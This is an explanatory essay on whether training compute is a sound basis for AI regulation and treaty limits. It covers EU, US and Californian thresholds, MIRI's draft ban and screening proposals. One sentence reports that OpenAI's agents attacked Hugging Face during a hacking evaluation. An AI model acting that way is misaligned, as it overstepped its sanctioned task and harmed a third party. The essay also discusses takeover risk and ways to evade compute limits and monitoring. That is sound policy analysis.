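# Training compute as a proxy for AI risk: the case for treaty limits and the objections

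## What training compute is and how rules use it

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. The European Union and California already impose extra duties on developers whose models were trained with more than a set amount of compute, on the theory that models trained with more compute are more capable and so can do more damage. Several proposed treaties go further and would ban any training above a set amount. No such treaty is in force, and researchers disagree about whether compute is a sound basis for one. Some think it is, some would use compute only to select models for examination, and others would regulate something else, such as what a model can do in tests.

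### Counting operations

The unit of training compute is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one basic calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers with a decimal point. The counts are huge, so people write them as powers of ten. The number 10^25 is a 1 followed by 25 zeros, and adding one to the exponent means ten times as much compute.

Training compute is an amount, measured in FLOP, whereas chip makers advertise speed, in FLOP per second. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, likens compute to the distance a car has travelled, which would make FLOP per second the reading on the speedometer. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) give the example of Nvidia's A100, a chip used for AI training. It performs up to 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9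 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at full speed. At that rate, about 53,000 of these chips would reach 10^25 FLOP, the figure in EU law, in a week, and 5,300 would reach it in ten weeks. The training compute is the same in both cases, so a developer can't stay under a limit by training more slowly.

Chips in real training runs never sustain their top speed, so an estimate from hardware multiplies the number of chips, the seconds of use, the chip's top speed, and the share of that speed achieved. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) apply this method to an unnamed image generator whose maker reported 200,000 chip-hours. At a top speed of 300 trillion operations a second per chip and 50 per cent utilisation, that gives about 10^23 FLOP.

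A different estimate needs no knowledge of the hardware at all:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

In the formula C ≈ 6ND, C is the training compute, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model that training sets), and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing a token takes roughly 2, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about 4 more. The formula suits "dense" language models, which use every parameter to process every token. For models that use only some of their parameters on each token, engineers count only those.

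Training a model with 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens of text takes an estimated 6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) FLOP, or about 3.8 × 10^25. Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7 × 10^23 FLOP. The larger model uses about fifty times as much compute, though the amount of text is nearly the same.

Training compute depends on the amount of training data as well as the size of the model, so a smaller model can take more compute than a larger one. In one of the Commission's examples, a language model with 600 million parameters took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP because its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens. Another, with 3.8 billion parameters but only 3.3 trillion tokens, took 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, less than 60% as much.

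### Which operations count

Developers train a model in stages. In pre-training, which comes first and usually takes longest, the model learns to predict text or other data. Post-training then shapes its behaviour and skills, for instance through fine-tuning on chosen examples or reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Reasoning training is a type of post-training that teaches a model to work through a problem at length before it answers. Running the finished model is called inference, and the computation this uses, called inference-time compute, is not counted in the training total. Distillation is a training shortcut in which a developer trains one model (the student) on the outputs of another, usually stronger one (the teacher).

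Everyone counts pre-training compute, and Heim and Koessler would count only that. They point out that the research linking compute to performance is based on pre-training compute, and that fine-tuning usually adds only about 1 per cent, or 14 per cent in the largest ordinary case they knew of. Other companies also fine-tune the same model, so a regulator would have to keep re-measuring it. They concede that post-training can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would, but they would detect that improvement by testing the model rather than by counting compute. The 1 per cent figure dates from 2024 and describes an older kind of fine-tuning, so it doesn't show how much compute a developer might now use for reasoning training.

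The EU AI Act, by contrast, counts the cumulative computation used to enhance a model before deployment, including fine-tuning. California's law also adds any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification to the original training run, according to the law firm Orrick in *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025).

A cumulative count of training compute needs detailed rules about what to include, and the European Commission has written some. If a developer generates 100 pieces of private training text with a model and keeps the best ten, the compute used to generate all 100 counts. Compute for safety tests doesn't count, nor does compute for failed experiments that only taught the engineers something. When a student model is distilled from a teacher model, the compute used to train the teacher doesn't count towards the student's total,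 so that total can be far smaller than the compute needed to produce the student. Developers may use any estimation method, provided that they believe the result is accurate to within 30 per cent. Because the legal thresholds differ by factors of ten, an error of that size wouldn't change which thresholds most models cross.

### What more compute buys

The best-established effect of training compute is on loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts data that it did not see in training. Lower is better. For a language model the usual measure is cross-entropy: take the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next, take the negative logarithm, and average over the whole test text. If the model typically gives the right token one chance in eight, the loss is about 2.1. At one chance in four it is about 1.4. (Perplexity, which some would write into law in place of compute,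 is the exponential of the loss, so 8 and 4 here.)

Scaling laws are equations, fitted to the results of many training runs, that relate loss to the scale of training. A standard form comes from Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, and N and D are parameters and tokens as before. E is the loss that would remain however far a developer scaled up, because no model can always predict the next word. A/N^a is the penalty for having too few parameters, and B/D^b is the penalty for having too little data. The researchers estimate E, A, B, a and b from the runs. Both penalties shrink as the model and the data grow, but slowly, because the exponents are well below 1. If a were 0.3, a round number for illustration, the 8-billion-parameter model above would have a size penalty a little over three times that of the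 405-billion-parameter one, even though it has only a fiftieth of the parameters.

Compute enters this formula indirectly, through C ≈ 6ND. A developer with a fixed compute budget C can train a large model on little text or a small model on a lot of text, and the choice affects the loss. The loss is lowest when a × A/N^a equals b × B/D^b. At that split, the part of the loss above E falls in proportion to 1/C^(ab/(a+b)). With a and b both at 0.3, that power is 0.15, so ten times the compute removes about 30 per cent of the loss above E.

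This is convenient for rule-makers because a cap on training compute also sets a minimum loss, so nobody who stays within the cap can train a model that predicts better than a certain level. Many models will do worse than that, if their makers divided the compute badly or chose a small model because it is cheaper to run.

But the floor applies only to the training method and data quality that the constants describe. A better algorithm or cleaner text changes the constants, so the same C gives a lower loss. The equation can therefore predict what happens when a developer scales up the same method, but not when someone finds a better one.

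### From loss to harm

Lawmakers use training compute as a proxy for risk, meaning a quantity they can measure that stands in for one they can't. Police similarly use alcohol on the breath as a proxy for dangerous driving. Some drivers over the limit would get home safely and some under it won't, but the test is quick, and alcohol and dangerous driving go together often enough for it to be useful.

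Compute can stand in for harm only if compute predicts loss, loss predicts general capability, general capability predicts specific dangerous capabilities, and those capabilities predict actual harm. Heim and Koessler, who favour compute thresholds, describe a slightly shorter version of this chain and say that none of its correlations is perfect. They call compute "a very crude proxy for risk".

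The link from compute to loss is the strongest, within the limits just described. Loss tracks general capability less closely. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* gives the example of GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI. Early versions scored close to zero on an arithmetic test, and scores then jumped well above chance at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to scoring that gives no credit for near misses, and say that the underlying improvement is gradual. They may well be right, but a regulator usually cares about the all-or-nothing outcome, such as whether a piece of attack code works. Heim and Koessler also note that larger models have done worse than smaller ones on some tasks, though in several of those cases still larger models recovered.

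General capability then has to turn into a specific ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network. That depends on the training data as well as the amount of computation. The Commission's guidelines give the hypothetical example of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that only transcribes speech. It would use more training compute than the 8-billion-parameter language model but be far less versatile.

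The harm a model causes depends on many things outside the model: how many people want to misuse it, whether AI helps defenders more than attackers, and how well institutions cope when something goes wrong. The same model could be harmless one year and dangerous the next, even though its training compute hasn't changed.

Even if each of the four links is strong, the whole chain can make a middling proxy. Suppose each link had a correlation of 0.9, where 1 is perfect, and each quantity depended only on the one before it. In a simple linear model, the correlation from end to end would be 0.9^4, or about 0.66. These figures are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones from end to end.

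A threshold, however, only has to separate models reasonably well at one point, so it doesn't need a tight correlation along the whole scale. How well it has to separate them depends on what happens to the models it misclassifies.

### The thresholds in existing law

Every training compute threshold now in law is a screening threshold. Somebody must report, test or review a model trained with more compute than the threshold, but none of these thresholds prohibits a developer from training one.

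The most developed example is in the EU AI Act. Its *Article 51*, in the European Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The law then classes it as a model with systemic risk. The 405-billion-parameter model above would be over this line and the 8-billion-parameter model far below it. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer of such a model must notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission can enforce these duties with fines. Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force* reports that the EU amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed many other obligations, but left the rules for general-purpose models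 on schedule.

A developer whose model is over the threshold can try to rebut the presumption by arguing that the model is not among the most capable or poses no systemic risk for some other reason. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties no longer apply. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. *Recital 111* of the Act, on the European Commission's site, describes the threshold as an initial figure that should change with technology and needs capability benchmarks alongside it.

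The Commission uses a much lower figure, 10^23 FLOP, to judge whether a model counts as general-purpose at all. This figure appears in the guidelines rather than the Act, is not binding, and applies only to models that can generate language, or images or video from text. The 8-billion-parameter model would qualify, and its developer would have the lighter duties, such as technical documentation and a copyright policy. There are exceptions in both directions here too. The speech transcriber, for example, is over the figure but too narrow to count. The consultation draft had proposed 10^22, according to Orrick's comparison of the two texts, *EU Commission* (2025). The Commission raised the figure tenfold before it took effect, after deciding that some of its reference models, which academic groups and non-profits had built purely for research, were not the kind the Act was meant for.

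President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) set the first compute threshold in the United States. It required companies to tell the government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations, share the results of safety tests and report how they protected the model's parameters. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA or proteins, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. The two thresholds reflect the fact that the same amount of compute can pose very different dangers depending on the data. President Trump revoked the order when he took office in 2025.

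California then adopted its own compute threshold. Governor Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, an earlier bill with such a threshold, but on 29 September 2025 he signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. It applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so even the 405-billion-parameter model would fall below the threshold. The law mainly requires transparency. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, written before the bill passed, said it would require large developers to publish how they test their models and plan to prevent catastrophes. In the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), the legislature conceded that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks too, and that addressing those risks may require further legislation.

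The version of New York's RAISE Act that the state legislature passed in 2025 also used a threshold of 10^26 operations but, unlike the Californian bill, added a minimum in dollars, according to MultiState. The state has since finalised the law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) compares the EU Act, the revoked American order and Britain's emerging code of practice, and finds that none of them attaches any duty to inference-time compute.

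Treaty proposals, including a draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, call for a prohibition threshold, an amount of training compute above which nobody may train a model. A crude proxy is acceptable for a screening threshold. If it catches a harmless model, the developer loses some time to paperwork and tests, and in the EU can argue for an exemption. If it misses a dangerous one, the European Commission can still step in. Under a ban, a harmless model above the threshold is never built, so any good it would have done is lost and no test can reveal the mistake. A dangerous model below the threshold is legal unless some other rule covers it.

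## The case for banning training above a compute limit

The fullest proposal for such a ban comes from MIRI's Technical Governance Team. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) sets out a fifteen-article treaty that the United States and China would lead. The team defines artificial superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They think it could wipe out humanity and that nobody yet knows how to build it safely. In their view, even a 10 per cent chance of extinction would justify the treaty.

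### The terms of the draft

The draft bans training any new model with more than 10^24 FLOP, which is a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of California's. The 8-billion-parameter model from the previous section would fall just under the limit, while the 405-billion-parameter model used about 38 times the limit. MIRI's companion post, *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, estimates that a training run at the limit would cost about a million dollars.

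Training runs below 10^22 FLOP would need no permission. A developer planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would have to declare it in advance and show inspectors the training code, the data and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. The treaty's technical body could pause the run later if the partly trained model looked worrying. It could also make exceptions, even above 10^24 FLOP, for work such as self-driving cars, medical technology and safety evaluations.

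Models that exist when the treaty takes effect stay legal, however much compute was used to train them. Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and see no feasible way to stop people from using the ones that anyone can download. The draft instead bans post-training that uses more than 10^23 FLOP, so that people can make small changes to existing models but not large ones.

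Under the MIRI draft, unlike the EU Act, a developer cannot argue that its model is harmless, because any unauthorised training above the limits is treated as an attempt to build superintelligence. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the treaty, other countries could respond with sanctions or, as a last resort, a cyber or military attack on the facility. These are severe responses to base on training compute, which even its advocates describe as only "roughly" tracking capability.

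The technical body can propose changes to the thresholds, but the United States and China can each veto them. Its director can also make an emergency change, which lapses after thirty days unless both countries approve it. The body may test new models to find out whether the thresholds should change.

### Why not limit capabilities directly?

MIRI's team would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training, and a superintelligence may be impossible to contain once it exists.

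A developer can test a model partway through training, and the draft provides for that in the monitored range. But MIRI puts little trust in tests, because they are much better at showing that a model is dangerous than at showing that it is safe. Test conditions differ from real use, and testers often fail to draw out everything a model can do.

Testing can also cause harm. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation of their hacking skills. Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* lists the attack among the incidents behind the calls that September to slow down AI training.

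The strength of the timing argument depends on the danger. If the danger is that a model will help a novice make a biological weapon, most of it begins when the novice gets access. The developer can test the finished model and withhold it, provided that nobody steals it first. If the danger is a system that acts against its own developers, there may be no safe interval between training and harm. The argument is strong for MIRI's treaty, which is about the second danger, but much weaker for a ban aimed at ordinary misuse.

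Acting early also leaves governments with less to control, because until a dangerous model exists they only have to stop people training one. Once one exists, they also have to control what people run on their chips, which Scher and colleagues expect to be more intrusive. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) also lists limits on running models among the powers that authorities may need, alongside compute thresholds for training. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that existing models weren't obviously capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. Models have improved a great deal since, so by the team's own reasoning a ban on training alone would achieve less today than it would have then.

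Developers can estimate a training run's compute before it starts by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of training tokens, then by six. Nobody should therefore cross a compute limit by surprise, as they might with a capability limit. Inspectors can check the figure from outside, because large training runs need many chips for a long time. Compute is also expensive, so the limit falls mainly on developers with large budgets.

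Scher and colleagues also argue that a numerical limit makes diplomacy easier by preventing disputes about wording. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1974 to keep underground nuclear tests below 150 kilotons. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the displacement of warships, and its limits were low enough that navies had to scrap dozens of existing ships. These precedents show that rivals can agree on numerical limits, even painful ones, but they are less useful for deciding whether FLOP is the right thing to count. Kilotons measure the explosion itself, while training compute measures what went into a model. Compute is more like displacement, which is also only a proxy for how well a ship fights.

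### Restricting research as well

Under the scaling law in the previous section, a cap on compute sets a minimum loss only while training methods and data stay the same. Scher and colleagues therefore want to freeze both by law. Otherwise, they argue, developers who can't use more compute will find better algorithms.

Their draft would restrict research that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train. It would also restrict work on more efficient AI chips and on ways to spread training across scattered sites. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal. For training runs above 10^22 FLOP, the technical body would keep a list of approved techniques, and inspectors would check that the training code used nothing else.

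The team has three kinds of progress in mind. The first is the steady improvement of existing methods, which by the estimate they use cuts the compute needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year. The second is a sudden advance like the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Such an advance could come with little warning. The third is an approach different from today's deep learning that needs far less compute, and they admit that the treaty would fail if such an approach succeeded. They also say that restricting research is normally a bad idea and that they take no pleasure in proposing it.

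Restrictions that worked would keep models weaker and also make training compute a better proxy for risk. MIRI suggests that scaling laws might support solid predictions if research really halted, and the treaty's technical body could then choose its limits on better evidence. But negotiators have to choose the first limit before that evidence exists.

Enforcing the research restrictions would be harder than counting chips. Scher and colleagues find some reassurance in how few people can do this research, probably thousands or tens of thousands. Governments could interview them, and their colleagues could report violations. Inspectors could also review code, but *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that this works only on chips they already monitor. Code review can't stop someone from developing a better algorithm in a secret data centre and training with it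 there. The compute limit therefore needs the research ban to remain effective, and the ban can't be enforced unless inspectors have found nearly all the chips.

### A limit set by guesswork

MIRI acknowledges that nobody knows how much compute it would take to train a superintelligence, and it calls its own thresholds a gamble. They involve two gambles. The first is that 10^24 FLOP isn't enough to train a superintelligence with the methods and data that exist when the treaty starts. The second is that whatever people discover illegally afterwards won't make it possible with 10^22 FLOP, the level below which nobody has to declare a run.

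MIRI argues for a low limit with the analogy of a driver in fog who knows there is a cliff somewhere ahead and should therefore brake hard. This is a good reason to stop early, but it doesn't establish where to set the limit. On its own, it would support a limit of 10^23 FLOP, or 10^20, just as well.

The case for setting the limit at 10^24 FLOP is that models trained with about that much compute have turned out all right so far. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and the team that proposed the limit didn't consider models of that kind dangerous in the relevant sense. A limit a little below that seemed to leave some margin. The team also wanted to avoid restricting hobbyists, and accepts that a limit set too low would sacrifice a great deal of value.

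The team estimates that about one year of progress would make up for the threefold gap in training compute between the limit and DeepSeek-V3. They expected the treaty to take effect one to two years after they wrote, so by then a model trained at the limit might match or beat DeepSeek-V3. Such a model would be nowhere near a superintelligence. But the limit, though it sounds drastic in FLOP, would allow new models about as good as the near-frontier ones of 2025, and MIRI acknowledges that these models could be much better.

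Scher and colleagues also list the drawbacks of a ban. People would lose the benefits of more capable models, the United States would lose its lead, inspections could leak secrets, and a system for monitoring chips and researchers could help an authoritarian government. They respond to the last point that unrestricted development is worse, because it could leave the most powerful technology ever built in the hands of perhaps one to ten people. They don't claim that any government is ready to sign.

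### How much inspectors could check

The draft would let people keep a cluster of up to 16 H100s (Nvidia AI chips), or the equivalent, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. MIRI calculates that they would take 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, which it considers long enough that somebody might notice.

That figure needs some unpacking. It implies about 10^15 operations per chip per second, which is the H100's full rated speed when it works with 16-bit numbers, a speed that real runs don't reach. The notes to the treaty give the missing assumptions. The team supposed that the cheat would use 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but which the chip handles twice as fast, and would achieve half of the top speed. With 16-bit numbers and 40 per cent of top speed, the same run takes five years:

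10^24 ÷ (16 × 990 × 10^12 × 0.4) ≈ 1.6 × 10^8 seconds

The two-year figure is still the better one for planning, because a cheat would choose the fastest method that worked, but it covers only the main limit. On the same assumptions, 16 chips would take 73 days to reach the 10^23 limit on post-training and about a week to reach 10^22, the level at which a run must be declared. Scher and colleagues accept that people could pass that level undetected.

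A cheat could also use more than 16 chips. The following table extends the calculation to larger clusters, using the team's same assumptions about speed, and lists the results beside the team's guesses about which clusters governments could find.

| Number of H100s | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | How hard the cluster is to find, according to Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | Likely to be challenging |
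| 100 | 4 months | Quite difficult below this size |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Probably fairly easy |
| 100,000 | Under 3 hours | Easy |

A hidden cluster of 100 chips, about the size at which clusters become difficult to find, could exceed the compute limit in four months. Ten groups of 16 chips in different buildings could do it in ten weeks if they worked together efficiently, so the draft restricts research on distributed training. MIRI concedes that higher thresholds are easier to police and that it gave this little weight. It also says that a 16-chip cluster probably can't be monitored reliably.

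The biggest data centres, at the bottom of the table, pose a different problem. Governments know where they are, but one of them could pass the limit in an afternoon, so occasional inspections would be useless. The draft calls for continuous on-site monitoring, with cameras, measurements of power use, and repeat runs of declared work to see whether the results match. With the methods of 2025, chips had to exchange far more data during training than during inference, so inspectors could also require slow cables that would let the chips run models but not train large ones.

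Governments could track new chips more easily than chips already sold. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) describes a supply chain in which one company, ASML, makes all the extreme ultraviolet machines for printing advanced chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory, and TSMC of Taiwan fabricates almost all the advanced processors. A secret factory for frontier AI chips isn't feasible today. Smuggling gets easier as the number of chips needed falls, though the paper finds no particular cluster size at which control fails. *The Closing Window* (2026) agrees that new production is considerably easier to follow, and warns that untracked chips make better algorithms and distributed training more dangerous. Chips already sold matter a great deal under MIRI's low limit, because it would take fewer of them to exceed it.

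Even good monitoring would leave some doubt, and governments would have to decide how much to accept. In 1963 Nikita Khrushchev offered the United States three inspections a year to police a complete ban on nuclear tests, and Washington asked for seven. An August 2026 article in War on the Rocks recalls that both numbers were political judgements about acceptable uncertainty, and neither came from a seismologist. The talks on a complete ban failed, and the treaty the two countries signed that year didn't ban underground tests, which seismologists couldn't always tell from earthquakes.

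The article discusses a milder agreement than MIRI's, in which the United States and China would declare large training runs rather than forbid them. Inspections under that agreement or a ban could expose sensitive information, because the same cluster may serve researchers, paying customers, spies and soldiers. While confirming that one training run stayed under a threshold, an inspector might learn how fast a country can mobilise its computing power and where the bottlenecks are. The author would like records that prove compliance and reveal nothing else, but calls it conjecture whether such records could hold up against a determined state.

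The article also distinguishes three ways around a compute limit. Developers can hide a cluster, which is a detection problem, or split a run between several firms or countries, which is an accounting problem. They can also use a better algorithm, which lets them obey the rule and still get an unexpectedly capable model. Inspectors could count every operation correctly and still not anticipate that model's capabilities.

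### Other designs for a pause

In 2023, a draft treaty for a global compute cap proposed a ban on training above 10^24 FLOP, safety regulation from 10^21 FLOP, and a conference at least once a year to review the ban. MIRI's team chose the same 10^24 figure for its main limit two years later, although they said a given amount of compute had come to yield much more capability in the meantime. In 2025, another group proposed a "compute pause button", which could involve changing chips to enforce a ceiling on FLOP.

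In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed a "hardwired pause" in a working paper. The pause would work mainly by restricting the supply of chips. William Fithian and Wesley Holliday, who co-wrote the paper, told Nautilus that factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make inference-only chips, which run existing models well but are impractical for training new ones. The pause would last perhaps ten years, during which governments would have to register existing training chips and monitor their use.

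Better training methods threaten this plan too, but gradually. *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, an op-ed by Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday that Mint carried in English, estimates that a pause could last a decade or more, depending partly on how fast training becomes more efficient. As it does, a cheater needs fewer of the old chips and can hide them more easily. MIRI would try to stop this progress by restricting research, whereas the op-ed treats it as one factor in how long the pause can last. The op-ed would even allow internationally governed "scientific preserves" where researchers could keep using training chips in the open.

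Verification also looks much easier for the hardwired pause than for MIRI's plan, mainly because the pause is meant to catch much bigger violations. Fithian estimates that OpenAI trained its GPT-6 Astra model on more than 100,000 chips over four to six months, and the op-ed estimates that going significantly beyond Astra would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years. If each of Astra's chips did only as much work as an H100 in MIRI's calculation, four months of training would come to about 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times MIRI's limit. The op-ed concedes that it may be impossible to catch a person training a small model on one computer, but such a model doesn't threaten the pause. Even so, Fithian told Nautilus that the verification tools will need more time before they are solid.

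Other plans don't need a FLOP limit. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that, as a domestic stopgap, the government could make companies spend all their compute on inference for outside users. *AI breakout time, a mechanism for an enforceable AI pause* draws on the former nuclear deal with Iran and proposes limiting how quickly a country that abandoned the agreement could build a forbidden system. An inspector would then care about a country's stock of chips as much as about any single training run.

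A long pause is harder to maintain if the stock of chips keeps growing. Semafor reports that the AI Futures Project, a research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, is calling for a temporary pause by the United States and China. In its scenario, called Plan A, the two countries stop in 2035, when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) points out that compute would keep growing during the pause, so each year a secret project could catch up with the paused frontier faster, even if everyone else kept the rules. In the paper's model, halving the cost of monitoring sustains cooperation until about the thirty-second month, while doubling it makes cooperation impossible from the start. MIRI's draft offers a partial remedy by allowing the United States and China to jointly cap annual production of AI chips.

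### Stopping superintelligence or freezing the frontier

A compute limit can serve two aims. One is to prevent anyone from training a superintelligence, which is what MIRI wants. The other is to stop developers from training any model better than existing ones, which someone worried about mass unemployment might want. MIRI describes this second aim without adopting it, but still recommends keeping new models below today's frontier as a precaution, because nobody knows where the danger starts.

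A compute limit meant to prevent superintelligence can work even if compute is only a loose proxy for capability. One model trained with 10^23 FLOP may beat another trained with 10^24, but this doesn't matter if neither comes anywhere near superintelligence. The limit only has to be below the amount of compute at which superintelligence becomes possible, though nobody can check this safely. A hundred harmless models trained just under the limit would be some evidence that it is low enough, but the next model could still be dangerous if it used a better method.

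A freeze on capabilities needs training compute to track capability much more closely, because it would fail if a single cleverly designed training run under the limit produced a model better than the best existing ones. But people could detect that failure and would probably survive it. The technical body could test each new model against the best older ones and lower the limit if the new model did better.

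MIRI's terms are further from a freeze than the low limit suggests. The best existing models would stay in use, and many of them took far more than 10^24 FLOP to train. Developers could give each of them up to 10^23 FLOP of further post-training, and could perhaps use them to train smaller models. For some time, the most capable model in the world would probably be an old one with new post-training, so a freeze would depend more on the 10^23 FLOP limit on post-training than on the 10^24 FLOP limit on training new models.

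The two aims also lead to different decisions when the limits come up for review. If years of tests found nothing alarming in models trained with 10^24 FLOP, and research had stopped, MIRI could agree to raise the limit without contradicting its aim. Someone who wanted a freeze would have no reason to raise the limit so far that it no longer held back anything new, and would have to lower it every time training methods improved.

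## The case for using compute only to choose which models to examine

Heim and Koessler think training compute is the best measure regulators have for picking out general-purpose models that might be dangerous, but they wouldn't use it to decide what happens to those models. Under their scheme, a developer whose model exceeds a compute threshold has to notify the government, test the model for dangerous abilities and assess the risks. The test results and risk assessment determine which safeguards the model needs.

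Heim and Koessler argue that regulators have to trade off how easy a measure is to use against how closely it tracks risk. Capability tests are a better guide to risk than compute, but they are slow, expensive and open to dispute. They conclude that regulators should use compute, a crude measure, to trigger only cheap and provisional requirements, and base costly and final ones on better measures. They would allow some precautions based on compute alone, such as protecting a model from theft, as long as the developer can drop them if the model turns out to be harmless.

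Other regulations already work this way. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks they pose to society. The number of users triggers the assessment but doesn't determine its findings.

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, argue more explicitly that compute is too far removed from risk to define when a risky activity may go ahead, which is how a ban would use it. They would ideally use risk thresholds, which limit the estimated likelihood and severity of harm. American aviation guidance, for example, sets a limit of one in a billion per flight-hour on the probability of failures that prevent a safe flight and landing. Nobody can yet estimate the risks of AI that well, so they recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds for now, including for decisions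 to pause.

Matteo Pistillo and three co-authors give the legal version of this position in *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*. They call a threshold "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny", and want regulators to be able to change it quickly. The US Congress could, for instance, let an agency put a new threshold into effect before taking public comments.

*Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an opinion article in the AI policy publication Transformer, argues against replacing compute thresholds with direct tests of every model. That would mean thousands of tests on models that nobody expects to be dangerous, which many start-ups couldn't afford. The article instead proposes setting the threshold just above the existing generation of models, testing every model that exceeds it, and raising the threshold if the tests find nothing alarming.

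### The two kinds of error

Any threshold will catch some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones. In an invented example, developers plan 100 training runs, and 10 exceed the compute threshold. Three of the 100 would produce dangerous models, two above the threshold and one below it.

| Planned runs | Under a screen | Under a ban |
|---|---|---|
| 8 harmless, above the threshold | 8 needless reviews | 8 useful models never built |
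| 2 dangerous, above the threshold | Reviewed, and restricted if the tests find the danger | Never built |
| 1 dangerous, below the threshold | Missed | Missed |
| 89 harmless, below the threshold | Unaffected | Unaffected |

Compute is equally accurate in both columns. Two of the ten runs above the threshold are dangerous, compared with one in ninety below it, so a regulator who can test only ten models should test those ten. But the threshold misclassifies the other eight, and only a screen can correct those errors.

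That comparison flatters the screen, because it assumes the tests work. Let q be the chance that they fail to spot a dangerous model, M the harm such a model does if it gets through, and V the value of a harmless model that nobody builds. The dangerous model below the threshold does the same harm either way, so it cancels out. The screen's remaining errors cost 2qM and the ban's cost 8V. Leaving aside the cost of reviews and of enforcing the ban, the ban is better when

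2qM > 8V, or qM > 4V

If the tests miss one dangerous model in ten, the ban is the better policy only when a dangerous model does more than 40 times as much harm as a harmless one does good. A model that makes fraud somewhat easier probably wouldn't do that much harm. A model that could wipe out humanity would easily justify the ban, even if the tests missed only one such model in a thousand.

Irreversible harm also makes it more important to catch dangerous models below the threshold. After an incident with limited harm, a regulator can restrict the model and fix the rule, but if the harm is irreversible, that response comes too late. A ban that applies only above the threshold would fail to prevent such harm, just as a screen would. The possibility of irreversible harm is therefore an argument for a lower threshold as well as for a ban.

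### Raising or lowering the threshold

Suppose that, in the same invented example, a lower threshold would cover 40 runs, including all three dangerous ones, and a higher threshold would cover four runs, one of them dangerous.

| Threshold | Runs above it | Harmless runs caught | Dangerous runs missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Original | 10 | 8 | 1 |
| Lower | 40 | 37 | 0 |

Moving from the original threshold to the lower one catches one more dangerous run and 29 more harmless ones. A ban would block those 29 useful models, while a screen would only add the nuisance of reviewing them.

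A screen can therefore usually have a lower threshold than a ban. Heim and Koessler likewise say that stricter requirements should come with higher thresholds, all else being equal. But MIRI's ban would start at 10^24 FLOP, below the screening thresholds of the EU and California. In 2024, Heim and Koessler described even a screen between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP as very cautious. MIRI answers that all else isn't equal, because missing one dangerous model could mean extinction.

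A threshold low enough to catch every kind of dangerous model would cover too many developers. Specialised biology tools, for example, generally take about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models. Data quality also matters much more for these tools, and Heim and Koessler aren't sure that a compute threshold makes sense for them.

It also isn't obvious whether a threshold should rise or fall over time. There is reason to lower it as algorithms improve, and to raise it if tests show that models of a certain size are harmless. Cheaper chips bring smaller companies over the threshold without making a given amount of compute more dangerous. A regulator could raise the threshold to spare them, but that would mean accepting more risk.

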